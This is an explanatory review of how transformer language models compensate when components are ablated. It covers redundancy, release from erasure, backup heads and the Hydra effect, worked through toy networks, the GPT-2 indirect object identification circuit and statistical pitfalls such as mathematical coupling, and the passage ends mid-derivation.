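# Redundancy and self-repair in transformers after ablation, and the tests that tell them from the Hydra effect

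## Ablation, redundancy, self-repair and the Hydra effect

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. To find out what one part of a trained transformer does, researchers often ablate it, which means switching it off and seeing how the output changes. Ablating an important part often has surprisingly little effect. The model still gives the right answer, although other measurements show that the part had been contributing to it.

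When a network still works after one of its parts is ablated, there are three possible explanations. The network may have had spare capacity all along, so that what remained was enough. A later part may have been counteracting the ablated one, so that the ablation removed both the part's effect and the opposition to it. Or another part may have increased its own contribution and taken over the lost function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this last possibility after the monster of Greek myth that regrows its severed heads. The model's weights stay fixed in these experiments, so any compensation has to happen within a single forward pass, the computation that leads from an input text to a prediction.

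### From components to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits with a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. An MLP uses thousands of neurons to transform the information at a single position.

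The outputs of these parts add up, which makes ablation convenient in transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the architecture in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each position that starts out as the encoding of the token there. Each head and each MLP reads the stream and adds its output back in, so the final stream is the sum of the original encoding and all these outputs. The heads in a layer also work independently of each other, so researchers can treat each one as a separate contributor. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a whole layer.

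To get the logits, the model multiplies the final stream by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. If the final stream is r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ and the row for the right answer is w, then, up to a constant,

logit = w·r = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ

and each term is one component's share of the score. There is a complication. The model first divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called normalisation, and the split into shares is exact only while that divisor stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that it does not stay fixed. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, the model then divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow a little. So part of an answer's survival may come from arithmetic, with no component responding to the loss at all.

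### What goes in place of the missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero is an arbitrary choice. A component may write nearly the same vector on every input, and later components may depend on that constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave this as a likely reason for their noisy results with zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

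Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, replacing the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The deviation depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names, so the replacement kept the information that a name was present but not which name it was.

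Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it produced on a different input, so the replacement is a value the component really does produce. This adds noise, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts to average it out. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) covers these three methods and several more, including replacement with a constant chosen by optimisation.

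The choice of ablation method can reverse the sign of a result. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, could raise the correct token's score even though the head was supporting that token. The head was in the last attention layer, with only normalisation after it, so the rise came from the change in normalisation scale.

### Direct and total effect

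Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. That is its direct effect: what the head itself contributes, with all other components held at their normal outputs. Now ablate the head, let everything after it recompute from the altered stream, and suppose the answer's logit falls by only 0.2. That fall is the total effect. Rushing and Nanda, from whom the example comes, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

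self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect) = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Ablating a head removes its own contribution and also deprives later components of input they may need, so one might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. This is true of some components, such as a head that prepares information for other heads, which can have almost no direct effect and a large total effect. Neither effect measures a component's "true" importance, and the only puzzling case is a sizeable direct effect with a small total effect.

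### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this task. They measured the logit margin, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Below, "damage" means a fall in this margin or in its counterpart on another task.

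One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to groups of attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others turn attention away from it. Three name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. Two negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

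Backup name-mover heads are supposed to do little of this copying in the intact model and to start once the regular name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues found them when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. Of the eight backup heads they listed, four closely resembled name movers, while one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the wrong name. Rushing and Nanda add that some backup heads move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. So "backup" describes what a head does on this task, and probably not a special type of head.

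IOI remains the usual test bed because so much is known about the heads involved, although the task is narrow and the model is old. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues used it to study compression in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). In Pythia-410M, they used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten name-retrieving heads to four bits. The direct contribution of those heads fell by 1.70 logits but the margin fell by only 0.54, so measuring only the output would have missed two thirds of the damage to the heads.

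### Three words that authors use differently

Redundancy means that several components can supply the same function or information, whether or not any of them changes when another is lost. If two heads each add 0.5 to a margin of 3, ablating one leaves a margin of 2.5. The answer survives, but the total effect equals the direct effect, so nothing has been repaired. Wang and colleagues give a purer case in which two identical circuits run in parallel and the output is correct if either works. Removing one does not change what the other does. They doubt that training would produce perfect duplicates, but point out that components can look interchangeable on a narrow task such as IOI and still differ on other tasks.

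Self-repair covers any later changes that make the total effect smaller than the lost direct effect. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as compensation by later components for the ablation of earlier ones. Very different changes can produce the same direct and total effects. Suppose the ablated head contributed +0.5 to the logit. If a later component contributed −0.3 in response to that head, ablation removes both contributions and the logit falls by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this release from erasure "anti-erasure". The logit also falls by 0.2 if a later head's supporting contribution instead grows from +0.1 to +0.4 after the ablation.

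Only the second event is a Hydra effect in the narrow sense, in which another component's own support for the answer grows after the ablation and takes over the lost function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is release, the effect of a counterweight that was already opposing the signal before the ablation. Undamaged models do contain counterforces of some kind. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. But they measured the directions of whole layer outputs on ordinary text, so their result makes release plausible without showing that it accounts for any particular case of repair.

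McGrath and colleagues use "Hydra effect" for attention layers whose contribution grows after an ablation, and "erasure" for MLP layers that suppress the answer and do so less once the supporting attention layer is gone. They concede in a footnote that the name "Hydra" is not quite apt, because sometimes only one head's contribution grows and the answer still ends up weaker on average, whereas the mythical Hydra came back stronger. They also apply the distinction inconsistently. At one layer they credit the Hydra effect with explaining 92% of the variation in the downstream response, but shortly afterwards they attribute almost all of that layer's response to the erasing MLPs.

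Later usage is looser still:

| Work | What "Hydra effect" covers |
|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Growing contributions from later attention, as in the original |
| Rushing and Nanda | An earlier name under which self-repair was explored |

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use "the Hydra effect" for a dormant backup that becomes active. This adds a condition, because a component's contribution can grow without the component having been dormant. *Momentum Attention* (2026) also describes dormant heads taking over from a single ablated head, and credits the finding to McGrath and colleagues, who ablated whole attention layers. Kousar and Zia (2026) treat "self-repair" and "the Hydra effect" as two names for one thing in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of image classifiers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*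 (2025) uses the term for redundant pathways that are each sufficient on their own. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether anyone observed a contribution grow.

### Why a small effect is hard to read

The distinction matters because people often take a small ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers removed heads, and describes a few heads as critical and most as dispensable. In one translation model, 18 of the 48 heads caused only minimal drops when ablated. This is useful to someone who wants a smaller model, provided they retest the remaining heads after each removal, but it does not show that the 18 heads do nothing.

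*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that ablating the components of one group individually changed accuracy on a sorting task by 3.1% on average, while ablating the whole group reduced it by 43.8%. The paper describes the joint loss as fourteen times what the single results predict, but it gets that factor by dividing the joint loss by the average single loss. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses would be fairer. Under either comparison, small effects from single ablations don't show that the group is unimportant.

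According to *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), the measured loss understates what an ablated component does when other components compensate for it. Backups are even harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda ask what to conclude about a head with a large direct effect when the rest of the network fully compensates for its ablation. The head could be called irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and the ablation result is consistent with both descriptions.

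### Null models and the question to settle

Methods for explaining neural networks can return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which a dead salmon was put in a brain scanner and shown photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number and some passed by chance.

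A null model helps guard against misreading an ablation. It describes what one would measure if the claimed effect were absent, and an observed value counts as evidence only to the extent that it differs from that baseline. Kousar and Zia built a null model for ablation by shuffling the entries of the change that an ablation makes to the residual stream, then adding the shuffled version in the same place. Shuffling preserves the size of the change but removes its relation to what the component computed. If the shuffled change does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage reflects the size and place of the disturbance and gives little evidence about the component's content.

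How unusual a result looks depends on the null model. Patrawala and colleagues count one layer as correcting the previous one when the cosine similarity of their outputs (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) is −0.1 or lower. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, the standard deviation of this measure is 1/64, so −0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. When they instead drew outputs independently from those the layers actually produce, which share some directions, a typical correction was only about three standard deviations out. Both null models treat neighbouring layers as independent, although each layer's input includes the previous layer's output. A result that beats either null model is therefore not just noise, but it doesn't show that one layer causes the other's response, which they tested with separate interventions.

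Claims about the Hydra effect also need a control. Many later components shift a little after any ablation, and eight of the surviving heads will always rank highest, whether or not the ablation recruited them. A suitable control would disturb the model equally strongly at a similar depth but target other content, to test whether the same heads rise as much.

When a function survives an ablation, the possible explanations predict different behavior in the remaining components. If spare capacity was enough, they should do what they did before. If a counterforce was released, some component should have opposed the answer in the intact model and should oppose it less after the ablation. A Hydra effect requires a supporting contribution to rise above its normal level and the surviving margin to depend on that rise. Seeing the rise once is not sufficient because, as Ahmad and colleagues point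 out, a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on when a signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to it.

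## Theory: why different networks can survive the same ablation

Arithmetic on four toy networks shows which measurements can distinguish between spare capacity, a released counterforce and a backup. In each network, the components' outputs add up to the logit margin, as they do in a transformer while the normalisation stays fixed. The intact margin is 4, and component A supplies 2 of it. Every ablation sets a component's output to zero.

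1. **Surplus.** A and B each add 2, and B never changes.
2. **Erasure.** A adds 2, C adds 3, and E subtracts half of whatever A adds, so E = −0.5A.
3. **Switched backup.** A and C each add 2. B adds nothing while any of A's signal remains, and adds 2 once A is gone.
4. **Graded backup.** A and C each add 2, and B makes up whatever A fails to supply, so B = 2 − A.

C is the same whatever happens to A. Call B, or E in the erasure network, A's partner.

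| Margin after the intervention | Surplus | Erasure | Switched backup | Graded backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove half of A | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Remove the partner | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove A and the partner | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A, freeze the partner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the surplus network, removing A leaves a margin of 2 from B, and removing both leaves 0. In the erasure network, A contributes 2, C contributes 3 and E subtracts 1, so the margin starts at 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Without A, E has nothing to subtract, so the margin is the 3 from C, and removing E as well doesn't change it. With half of A, the margin is 1 + 3 − 0.5 = 3.5.

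With either backup, the margin stays at 4 when A is removed and falls to 2, all from C, when B is removed too. When A is at half strength, the switched backup is still off, so the margin is 1 from A plus 2 from C, or 3. The graded backup supplies another 1, which keeps the margin at 4.

Freezing the partner holds it at its intact output, which is 2, −1, 0 and 0 in the four networks. The margin without A is then always 2, because only the partner can respond to the ablation, and without that response the total effect of removing A equals its direct effect.

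### Accuracy hides the difference between surplus and repair

If an answer counts as correct whenever the margin is above zero, all four networks keep perfect accuracy without A. Only the margins show that, of the 2 that A supplied, the surplus network made up none, erasure made up 1, and the backups made up 2.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the difficulty to the idea of causation behind most ablation studies. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. When two causes are each sufficient (overdetermination), the event depends on neither, so a search that removes one cause at a time misses both. The surplus network is such a case if the event is a correct answer, but not if the outcome is the size of the margin, because removing either component then reduces the margin by 2 and the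 search finds both.

The backups resemble another of Mueller's examples, taken from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had not rolled. In the backup networks, the ablation corresponds to the boulder and B's response to the ducking. B's response preserves the margin, and only the ablation could produce that response.

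### Freezing and joint ablation measure the same change

Write p₀ for the partner's contribution in the intact network and p₁ for its contribution once A is gone. Then the damage in each case is:

- removing A: 2 + p₀ − p₁
- removing the partner: p₀
- removing both: 2 + p₀

The joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages by p₁ − p₀, an excess called the joint-ablation interaction. Freezing the partner after removing A also lowers the margin by p₁ − p₀. In these networks, both experiments therefore measure the change in the partner's contribution, which is 0 for surplus, 1 for erasure and 2 for both backups.

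A positive value rules out pure surplus. To distinguish a released counterforce from a backup, we need p₁ itself, the partner's support for the answer once A is gone. It equals the margin with only A removed minus the margin with both A and the partner removed, which is 3 − 3 = 0 for erasure and 4 − 2 = 2 for the backups. The surplus partner also supplies 2 once A is gone, but it supplied 2 before, so we need p₀ as well to distinguish it from a backup.

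Real models mix these cases. Gupta and colleagues use an exact identity to divide up the repair after they ablate heads that retrieve the answer:

fall in margin = lost direct contribution − release − backup − normalisation

"Release" is the change in heads already identified as suppressing the answer. "Backup" is the net change in all other surviving heads and MLP layers, and the last term covers the rescaling of the final stream. When they ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads of GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51.

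But the backup term sums the changes p₁ − p₀ over many components, so an MLP that opposed the answer less after ablation would raise it just as a recruited head would. The 0.51 is therefore an upper estimate of new support only if no other component lost support at the same time, and we cannot establish that from the identity alone.

### One straight line covers erasure and graded backup

In the erasure and graded backup networks, the partner's contribution is a straight-line function of A:

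partner = intercept + slope × A

The intercept is what the partner contributes when A is absent, and the slope describes how the partner responds to A. Erasure has intercept 0 and slope −0.5, and the graded backup has intercept 2 and slope −1. The surplus partner also fits, with intercept 2 and slope 0.

A negative slope can therefore come from either erasure or backup. Ahmad and colleagues, who fitted lines of this kind to measured responses, call any component with a negative slope a counterweight. By that definition the graded backup is also a counterweight, even though it never opposes the answer while A is between 0 and 2. A partner can also combine erasure and backup. If it contributes 1 − A, its contribution rises from −1 to +1 when A falls from 2 to 0. Half of that rise is release, as the partner stops opposing the answer, and half is new support.

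The switched and graded backups give the same results when A is intact and when A is fully removed, so only the half-removal row of the table separates them. With A at half strength, the switched network does worse than it does with A gone entirely, so its performance does not change linearly with A's strength.

### The two toy functions of McGrath and colleagues

McGrath and colleagues worked out a similar pair of cases. In their toy model an input u sets a component x to the value u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). They asked which functions f would leave y unchanged if someone set x to zero, and gave two answers:

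- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With erasure, y is always 0, and with self-repair it is always u. The erasure function is the second toy network with a slope of −1 and no C. Because the cancellation is complete, x had no net effect on the output before the ablation, so there was no effect to preserve.

The self-repair function is a switched backup that turns on fully whenever x differs from u, so removing half of x would give y = u/2 + u, an overshoot of 50%. The graded backup, f = u − x, matches it when x is intact and when x is zero, but does not overshoot when x is partly removed.

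The functions also need different information. Erasure needs only x, while self-repair also needs u. A counterforce can therefore work from A's output alone, but a backup must have another route to the information A was supplying.

McGrath and colleagues consider the two functions "surprisingly good models" of what they observed in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They found that at middle layers the compensation was roughly proportional, across prompts, to the direct effect they had removed. Both functions predict this, because setting x to zero removes a direct effect of u and f then rises by u, from −u to 0 in one and from 0 to u in the other. So the proportionality is evidence of compensation but doesn't show which type it is.

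### A backup can look irrelevant in the intact model

In both backup networks B contributes exactly nothing until A is damaged. Gong and colleagues prove their result about dormant backups, Proposition 1 in their paper, by constructing an example with two candidates, a backup and an irrelevant component. For a single score the construction is:

score = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w

Here q is 1 while the primary set is in place and 0 after it is removed, and w is the amount at stake. The backup's activation b is normally 1 and becomes 0 when someone ablates it. The irrelevant component also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

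When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any value of b, so ablating the backup doesn't change the score. Ablating the irrelevant component doesn't change it either. The derivative of the score with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is also zero. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, and no measure based only on these three quantities can distinguish them.

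Removing the primary set makes q = 0. The bracket then equals b, which is still 1, so the score does not change. Ablating the backup as well now lowers the score by w, whereas ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect. The primary set is also hard to spot, because removing it alone did not change the score.

This is the graded backup in different notation. With w = 2, q = A/2 and a base of 2, the formula becomes 2 + A + (2 − A)·b.

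The proposition shows that such a case can exist, but not that training produces one. It does not rule out finding the backup by studying the weights or by ablating several components together. Real backups also contribute more before ablation. Gong and colleagues found that the eight known backup heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small add 0.57 to the margin while the name movers are still in place. Still, the proof explains why Gong and colleagues score a candidate by how much its ablation effect grows once the primary set is removed.

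### Interaction terms in activation patching

In Gong and colleagues' formula, the backup matters only through the product (1 − q)·b, so its effect depends on the state of another part of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that such dependence also affects ordinary ablation results.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy a component's output from one run into the other. In noising, which is resample ablation, they run the model on a clean prompt and replace the component's output with its output from a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore the component's clean output.

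One might expect both to give the component's effect. But the residual stream always carries information past a component to later layers, and patching leaves that information as it was. Let h be the component's clean output and r everything that bypasses it, let h′ and r′ be the same things on the corrupted prompt, and let Φ(r, h) be the final margin. Then:

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

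Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

interaction = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h) + Φ(r′, h′)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. In causal mediation terms, the natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect plus an interaction. The interaction is zero if Φ is the sum of one part that depends only on the component and another that depends only on the rest, as every linear function is.

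Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how far the component's output changes, how far the rest changes, and how curved the later computation is between the four runs. Attention, activation functions and normalisation all introduce curvature, so transformers usually have some interaction.

Denoising measures the component's effect while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt, and noising measures it while the rest processes the clean one. Both measurements therefore depend on context, although the word "pure" may suggest that denoising isolates what the component really does.

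The toy networks also show that a network can repair itself completely without an interaction. Suppose the corrupted prompt contains no information about the answer, so A, C and B's own source of information all fall to zero. In the graded backup network, noising A has no effect because B replaces it. Denoising A sets A to 2 and B to 0 − 2 = −2, which also has no effect. The interaction is therefore zero.

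In McGrath and colleagues' switched backup, B has nothing to supply on the corrupted prompt. Denoising A raises the margin by 2, and the interaction is −2. A zero interaction is therefore not evidence against self-repair.

### The interaction in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts used the same sentence templates with new names, none repeated. Some results, in logits, are below (L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9).

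| Head | Role on the task | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.48 | +0.11 | −0.37 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |

L9H9 ranks first of all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, where it even looks harmful. On a clean prompt other heads can do the same work, so ablating one name mover has little effect. On a corrupted prompt the other heads aren't doing that work, so restoring one name mover has more effect. L5H5 ranks higher by noising than by denoising, because its output is useful only when later heads have the right names to act on.

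Five of the eight backup heads have a negative interaction, as expected for heads whose functions overlap with those of other heads. But a negative interaction does not identify the heads that respond when the name movers are ablated. To find those heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute a cross-interaction, the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, which corresponds to p₁ − p₀ in the toy networks.

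Overlap between heads gives the interaction and the cross-interaction opposite signs, which are easy to confuse. The interaction is negative because a head matters less while the others are working, and the cross-interaction is positive because the head matters more once the others are removed.

L10H10 has the most negative interaction of the eight, but its cross-interaction with the three name movers is indistinguishable from zero. L11H2 has no measurable interaction but has the largest cross-interaction, +0.60. In the intact model, L11H2 favours the wrong name, with an effect of −0.36. If we treat the three name movers as a single unit, removing them changes L11H2's effect to about −0.36 + 0.60 = +0.24, so it then favours the right name, like the toy partner that contributes 1 − A. More than half of this change is release, although L11H2 has been listed as a backup since the circuit was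 first described.

### Why the interaction is hard to remove

Noising underrates name movers, but ranking heads by denoising instead underrates others. L5H5 falls from second place to nineteenth, and L8H6, which helps turn attention away from the repeated name, falls from first to 133rd. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the later steps that would use these heads' output receive little of the information they need.

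Another idea is to choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one, because smaller changes produce a smaller interaction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising rose from 0.51 to 0.92. But part of this agreement arises because both methods miss the heads that detect repetition. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so these heads do almost the same thing on both prompts, and patching them has little effect.

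Patching whole groups of components does not remove the problem either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a group is the sum of each component's noising effect plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. In their example, GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

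Testing pairs of heads is not enough, because it can miss a head's interaction with a larger group. L11H2 has a cross-interaction of only 0.008 with L9H9, the strongest name mover, but 0.60 with all three name movers together.

Searching every combination would find such cases, but 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets, and current models have far more heads. Wang and colleagues avoided the search by removing the name movers as a group, which requires knowing the heads' roles in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest measuring the interaction to help find where a component's effect depends on context. This could narrow the search, but it would have missed L11H2 and would miss any other backup whose response is linear.

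## Experiments that remove components and watch the rest respond

Early ablation studies removed part of a trained network and measured only how well the network then performed. McGrath and colleagues trace the approach to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), which removed layers from image classifiers that, like transformers, keep a running sum of layer outputs. The layers often did not depend on one another, and the paper compared such a network to an ensemble of shallower ones.

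Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set attention heads in a translation model to zero one at a time, starting with the 96 self-attention heads that process the source sentence. Only 8 of the 96 made a statistically significant difference to the translation score, and in 4 of those 8 cases the score improved. At their threshold of p < 0.01, about one head in 96 would reach significance by chance. Most layers still worked with a single head left. The main exception was the last layer connecting the source sentence to the translation, where keeping only the best head lowered the score from 36 by more than 13 points.

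They also removed heads from the whole model in order of estimated importance. The translation model lost 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, a 2018 language model, lost 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. In *ElastiFormer* (2024), skipping a few heads or MLP layers in Gemma-2-2b-it, a more recent chat model, similarly had a negligible effect on its performance on mathematics and programming problems. Performance fell faster when skipping MLP layers than when skipping heads, and the pattern differed between the two types of problem.

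Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if performance stays about the same without it. All four toy networks in the previous section would meet that definition, because each kept its accuracy after losing component A. To find out whether the surviving components compensated for the loss, researchers had to measure them too.

### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues measured individual heads' direct effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with the output it gives when three unrelated names fill the sentence, held all the other heads at their normal outputs, and recorded the change in the logit margin. Later MLPs could still respond, so the measured effect includes what they do with the head's output. McGrath and colleagues instead count only what a layer itself adds to the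 logit.

Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, and the margin fell by only 5%. When they measured the remaining heads again, the main contributors to the answer were heads that had previously given it only slight support, which they called backup heads. Of the two negative name movers, one now opposed the answer less and the other, L10H7, supported it.

The list of eight backups is less definite than later work might suggest. Some of the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name also supported the answer after the ablation, but Wang and colleagues left them out because they already belonged to another group. Of the remaining heads, they kept eight with an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Two of the eight attend equally to both names and copy both, and L11H2 favors the wrong name. According to the main text, L9H7 copies the wrong name, but according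 to the appendix it writes negatively, which would lower that name's score and increase the margin.

### What the other heads contributed

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with zero ablation, on four samples of 96 prompts. The table gives their averages in logits. The changes and the row for MLPs and other sources were calculated by subtraction.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
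|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| MLPs and other sources | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
| **Margin** | **2.574** | **2.290** | **−0.284** |

The margin fell by 11%, compared with 5% in the original experiment, which used mean ablation and a wider range of sentences. The backup heads' contribution roughly tripled. Because Wang and colleagues had picked these heads partly for their large effects after the ablation, some of the rise they saw could have been due to chance. Gong and colleagues measured the same heads on new prompts, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

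Gong and colleagues say that the margin survives because the eight backups compensate. But the backups replaced only 44% of the lost 2.519 logits, and the other 133 heads replaced 46%. As a group, those other heads went from opposing the answer to supporting it. Normalisation can't explain this, because multiplying all contributions by the same positive factor can't change the sign of their sum. The group includes the two negative name movers, so release from their suppression probably accounts for part of the change. The group total isn't enough to tell how much, because either weaker suppression or stronger support could produce the same rise.

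The backup heads also appear to have had their own access to the answer, which a backup needs. In the intact model, they put an average of 0.19 of their attention from the end of the sentence on the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. One backup head, L10H6, put 0.29 of its attention there but added only 0.07 to the margin before the ablation, compared with 0.21 afterward.

Gupta and colleagues found the same combination in Pythia-410M when they removed ten name-retrieving heads one by one. The net backup response grew with each removal, while opposition from suppressing heads shrank towards zero. They also found repair in models from the OPT and Llama families, but the contribution they removed differed between models, so these results don't show which model repairs itself best. Ahmad and colleagues emphasize release more and classify all seven IOI heads that fit their model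 as counterweights, though their definition would also include a graded backup.

### Ablating whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues tested whether compensation occurs in a larger model and on a different task. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest, minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, rather than a margin between two answers.

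"The Hydra Effect" first measured the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on each prompt. It then ablated one layer at a time, replacing that layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effects of the later layers again.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially. The other attention layers hardly changed, while many MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. They call examples like this "largely anecdotal", so they measured the response for every layer and prompt.

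Their measure, the compensatory effect, adds up the changes in all later direct effects. For an ablation of attention layer m it is:

compensatory effect = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l > m, + Σ ΔDE(MLP layer l), for l ≥ m

ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum starts at layer m itself because each MLP comes after the attention block in its layer.

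For each ablated layer, McGrath and colleagues then compared the compensatory effect with the direct effect they had removed, across all prompts. The two were closely related only at intermediate depths. Early layers have almost no direct effect to compensate for, although removing them does great damage, and ablating one of the last few layers leaves little of the network downstream to respond. The fit was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. At every layer past layer 13, the fitted line had a slope below one, so the repair was incomplete. They estimate that it restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers.

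The source of the repair changed with depth. Ablating early layers changed the direct effects of attention layers considerably more than those of MLPs. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer. The closest fit therefore comes from a layer where the Hydra effect, in the narrow sense, contributes almost nothing.

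Growth in an attention layer's contribution may not be a Hydra effect. The total can rise because one of the layer's many heads suppresses the answer less, as L10H7 did in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so this remains possible for layer 20.

### The direct effect appears on both sides of the comparison

The 92% figure has a statistical problem. Let D be the direct effect that the ablation removes, T the damage (here the fall in the answer's logit) and C the compensatory effect. The ablated layer stops contributing D, and the later layers change their contributions by C, so the logit changes by C − D. The damage is therefore T = D − C, which means that

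C = D − T

apart from changes in normalisation and any small direct effect of the replacement output. A comparison of C with D therefore has D on both sides, and the two can be correlated even if D is unrelated to T.

Medical researchers call this problem mathematical coupling. In stroke research, a patient's recovery is the later score minus the first score, so comparing recovery with the first score uses the first score twice. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the standard demonstration, in which X and Y are random and unrelated, yet X correlates at about −0.71 with Y − X and the fitted slope is −1. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* concludes that in such a case the observed correlation should be compared with −0.71 instead of zero. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* warns of the same bias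 in studies of brain stimulation.

The same reasoning applies to ablations, although McGrath and colleagues do not make this calculation. Suppose T is unrelated to D across prompts, and its standard deviation is s times that of D. Then the share of the variance in C that D explains is

share explained = 1 / (1 + s²)

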